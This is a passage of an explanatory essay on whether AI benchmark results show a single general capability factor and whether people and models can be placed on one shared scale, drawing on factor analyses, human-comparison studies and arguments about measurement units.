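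All of these analyses find a large general factor among models, but they don't explain it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Claude was strong at agent tasks without being exceptional at advanced math.

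The narrow systems of 1988 show that the general factor doesn't come from the tasks themselves. If ten programs each score 100% on a different task and zero on the other nine, every pair of tasks has a correlation of −0.11, and there is no general factor. Today's models would produce a large general factor on many of the same tasks because each model attempts all of them.

### How progress over time can imitate one ability

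A general factor can also appear because the test-takers come from different years. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 2 to 18 because both increase with age, but they are only weakly related among ten-year-olds. Someone who analyzed the whole group without knowing the children's ages might conclude that a single ability explains both height and vocabulary.

The effect can be large enough to produce results like Zhu's. Suppose twelve benchmarks test unrelated abilities, but newer models score higher on all of them, with release date explaining 75% of the variance in each. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.75, and the first principal component explains (1 + 11 × 0.75) / 12, or 77%, of the total variance, close to the 79.4% that Zhu found. The benchmarks would be uncorrelated among models released on the same day.

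Zhu checked for this by estimating how each benchmark's scores changed with release date, subtracting that trend, and repeating the factor analysis on what was left. Release date explained about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the trend lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the share could even have risen slightly. When Zhu counted each model only once, the drop was 24.1 points.

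The general factor shrank, but it would have disappeared if it were only a shared trend. It was still the only factor to pass the random-number check. So even among models released at about the same time, some tend to be better than others across the board.

Model size may explain part of what remains. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open models, whose developers publish the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). He found that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for this number. According to Zhu, the average correlation between Kearns's tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Zhu could not run the same check on most leading models because companies rarely publish how large these models are.

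Larger and newer models are better at most benchmarks, so the general factor is a useful summary, though it may stop being useful if companies start to specialize. Epoch AI acknowledges that the range of dates affects its correlations, since models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. GPT-2, from 2019, scores lower than Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, at math, coding and nearly everything else, but that doesn't show whether math and coding require the same ability.

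### Adding people to the scale

None of these analyses includes people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added them to Epoch AI's scale by treating groups of people as extra models. The groups ranged from average people, many of them paid online workers, to top performers such as a math olympiad medalist.

With all the benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests that used to be hard for models, so their high scores implied great ability. Skilled people outside their own field had mostly taken very difficult science tests and scored badly. The lab removed eight of its 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, VPCT and the common-sense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande, because people find them easy. The groups then ranked in the expected order, with average people at 0.55,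 skilled generalists at 1.54, experts in the relevant field at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the experts.

This result can't be evidence that people and models share a scale, because the lab kept only benchmarks that fit a single scale. The lab was open about this selection. Missing scores also partly explain the odd ranking of people. When the lab filled in plausible scores for the experts on easy tests, most expert groups moved back above average people. More data would not remove the reversals between people and models, which are a separate problem.

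In September 2026, the lab restored the missing benchmarks and gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here c is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. The four values of θ are the test-taker's abilities, the values of a show how much the benchmark depends on each ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. This formula allows reversals. If counting objects depends only on θ₁ and chemistry only on θ₂, the formula can fit all four scores in the earlier example exactly by giving the person a high θ₁ and a low θ₂, and the model the opposite.

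The computer finds the abilities from the scores, and the lab then names each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every group |
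| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks and freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Below every group, but no recent model took the main tests |

The benchmarks measure less than the names of the abilities suggest. Every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups on the science ability, although the 2023 models were hardly better scientists than the experts. The lab suggests that these benchmarks mainly reward broad recall. On one set of chemistry questions, for instance, specialists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Humans may no longer lead in fluid intelligence, because GPT-6 Astra mastered the newer ARC-AGI-3 games soon afterward.

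Four abilities predict scores much better than one. The lab tested this by leaving out some scores and predicting them from the rest. On its measure of accuracy, four abilities did about 1,000 points better than a single scale, with a margin of error of 33. However, most of the test-takers are AI models, so much of the improvement could come from differences among models rather than between models and people.

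### How firm are the four abilities?

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. The analysis has to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from those few scores, and it also has to estimate the properties of every benchmark. When the lab tried this without further assumptions, repeated runs gave different sets of abilities.

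To get a stable answer, the lab added two assumptions. It required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, with similar rules for most of the other groups. It also assumed that each new version of a model was probably better than the last, unless the scores showed otherwise. Both are reasonable for benchmarks, but they assume part of what the analysis might otherwise test. The rule about experts puts people in something close to a single order from the start, though a chess master who can't swim would violate it.

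Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs reached a different answer that fitted the scores equally well. In those runs, the best models still had less fluid intelligence than average people but were about to pass every human group in agentic work. The choice of four abilities is also somewhat arbitrary. When the lab tried three, the runs split into two groups that produced different sets of abilities.

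Another weakness of the human groups is that no actual person has all the scores attributed to a "domain expert", who is a chemist on the chemistry questions and a biologist on the biology questions.

The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which suits some tasks better than others. If the formula averages the log-odds for a task that depends equally on the two abilities in the earlier example, the person would succeed 74% of the time and the model 66%. If the task instead requires success at both parts, the chances multiply to about 28% and 27%. Most physical chores are closer to the second case, because a robot that drops the eggs can't make an omelet even if its plan is perfect. The lab tried a version that multiplied the chances, but the calculation did not converge.

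### Why a general factor among models is not a shared scale

The case for one scale relies mostly on factor analyses of models alone, which can't show whether people and models find the same tasks hard. Zhu, like most researchers who use the method, first rescaled every benchmark so that its average score was zero. This makes tests with different scoring systems comparable but removes all information about which tests are harder. The analysis can then show only whether the models that do better than others on one test also do so on another.

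Suppose people who are better at counting objects are also better at chemistry, and the same is true among models. An analysis of either group alone would find one general factor. Yet people could still average 95% at counting and 30% at chemistry, while models average 30% and 90%. The reversal would appear only in a direct comparison of the two groups.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a single scale works fairly well for people because human brains resemble one another, and for language models because they also resemble one another. Lewis expects both scales to work less well if people took the benchmarks designed for models and models took human IQ tests.

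Haznitrama and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind, with eleven people and ten models. In one test, the player has to find a token hidden in one of several boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. Each time the player finds the token, it moves to a new box. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a list of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the list, but several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers also described the boxes in words, which shows that its main difficulty was using the picture.

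The researchers also ranked ten versions of this test and a card-sorting test from easiest to hardest. The order was largely the same across participants, with a median rank correlation of 0.79. The orders for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were similar to the order for people, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The other eight models had correlations near zero or below it. The set of tasks is very small, but the results suggest that people share an order of difficulty that most of these models did not. The two exceptions were among the strongest models, so the orders may become more alike as models improve.

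The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, points out that factor analysis also misses any ability shared by every test-taker, because such an ability can't explain differences between them. The same is true of an ability they all lack. This matters a great deal for Moravec's paradox. Nearly all healthy adults can walk across a room and pick up a cup, and no language model can do either without a robot. An analysis of people alone or of language models alone would therefore miss these skills, even though they are the largest difference between the two groups.

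In practice, researchers leave such skills out. The benchmarks in these studies consist of questions, puzzles, programs and computer tasks. VPCT comes closest to the physical world, but a model only has to say where a ball will land, not catch it. Lewis adds that, as he understands it, Epoch AI's index ignores vision benchmarks when it scores a model that can't process images. This is fair, but under the same rule, a language model without a body would lose no points for being unable to fold a shirt. The index therefore can't measure the movement skills in Moravec's comparison.

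The ADeLe Team proposes to define the scales before testing anyone. Its method uses written descriptions of each level to rate how much each task demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. A test-taker's ability is the level of demand it can usually handle. Because the ratings come from the tasks, a scale doesn't shift whenever someone releases a new model. In principle, the same scales could measure people, animals and robots. The first version predicted fairly well which unfamiliar questions 15 language models would get right, but those models are now old, and none of the 18 scales covers movement.

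### Order without equal units

Lewis mainly argues that these scales can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Epoch AI similarly says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on its index, which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Lewis replies that the size of the steps depends on the curve that turns scores into ability. With the logistic curve, raising a score from 80% to 90% takes twice as much extra ability as raising it from 50% to 60%. With a straight line, the two gains are equal. The benchmark data don't show which is right, because both fit about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation. Lewis concedes that this choice has little effect on the broad trend. Replacing every index value with the model's rank also gives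 nearly the same result, which suggests that most of the information in the index is about the order of the models.

Lewis is more worried about changes in the benchmarks. Those released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and they focus more on math, coding and long chains of reasoning, the areas where newer models are strongest. Progress on the index sped up in 2024, but he argues this may be partly because the meaning of "general capability" moved toward the models' strengths. He doesn't claim to have proved it, since models that really did improve faster could produce the same data.

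A scale can have equal units if every test separates test-takers equally sharply. A one-point advantage in ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, just as a 100-point lead in chess ratings means the same chance of winning at any level. But the units would still measure success at answering questions, and someone with twice the odds of answering a math question isn't necessarily twice as good at math. Chess is different because being better at chess means, by definition, being more likely to win.

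Without equal units, it makes little sense to say that machines are further behind people at grasping than they are ahead at chess. Forecasts also become less reliable. The Policy Lab extended its trend in a straight line to predict that models would pass top human performers in fluid intelligence by mid-2028, but stretching or compressing the upper part of the scale would change that date. The argument about reversals is unaffected, because it depends only on who does better at each task, and stretching a scale doesn't change that.
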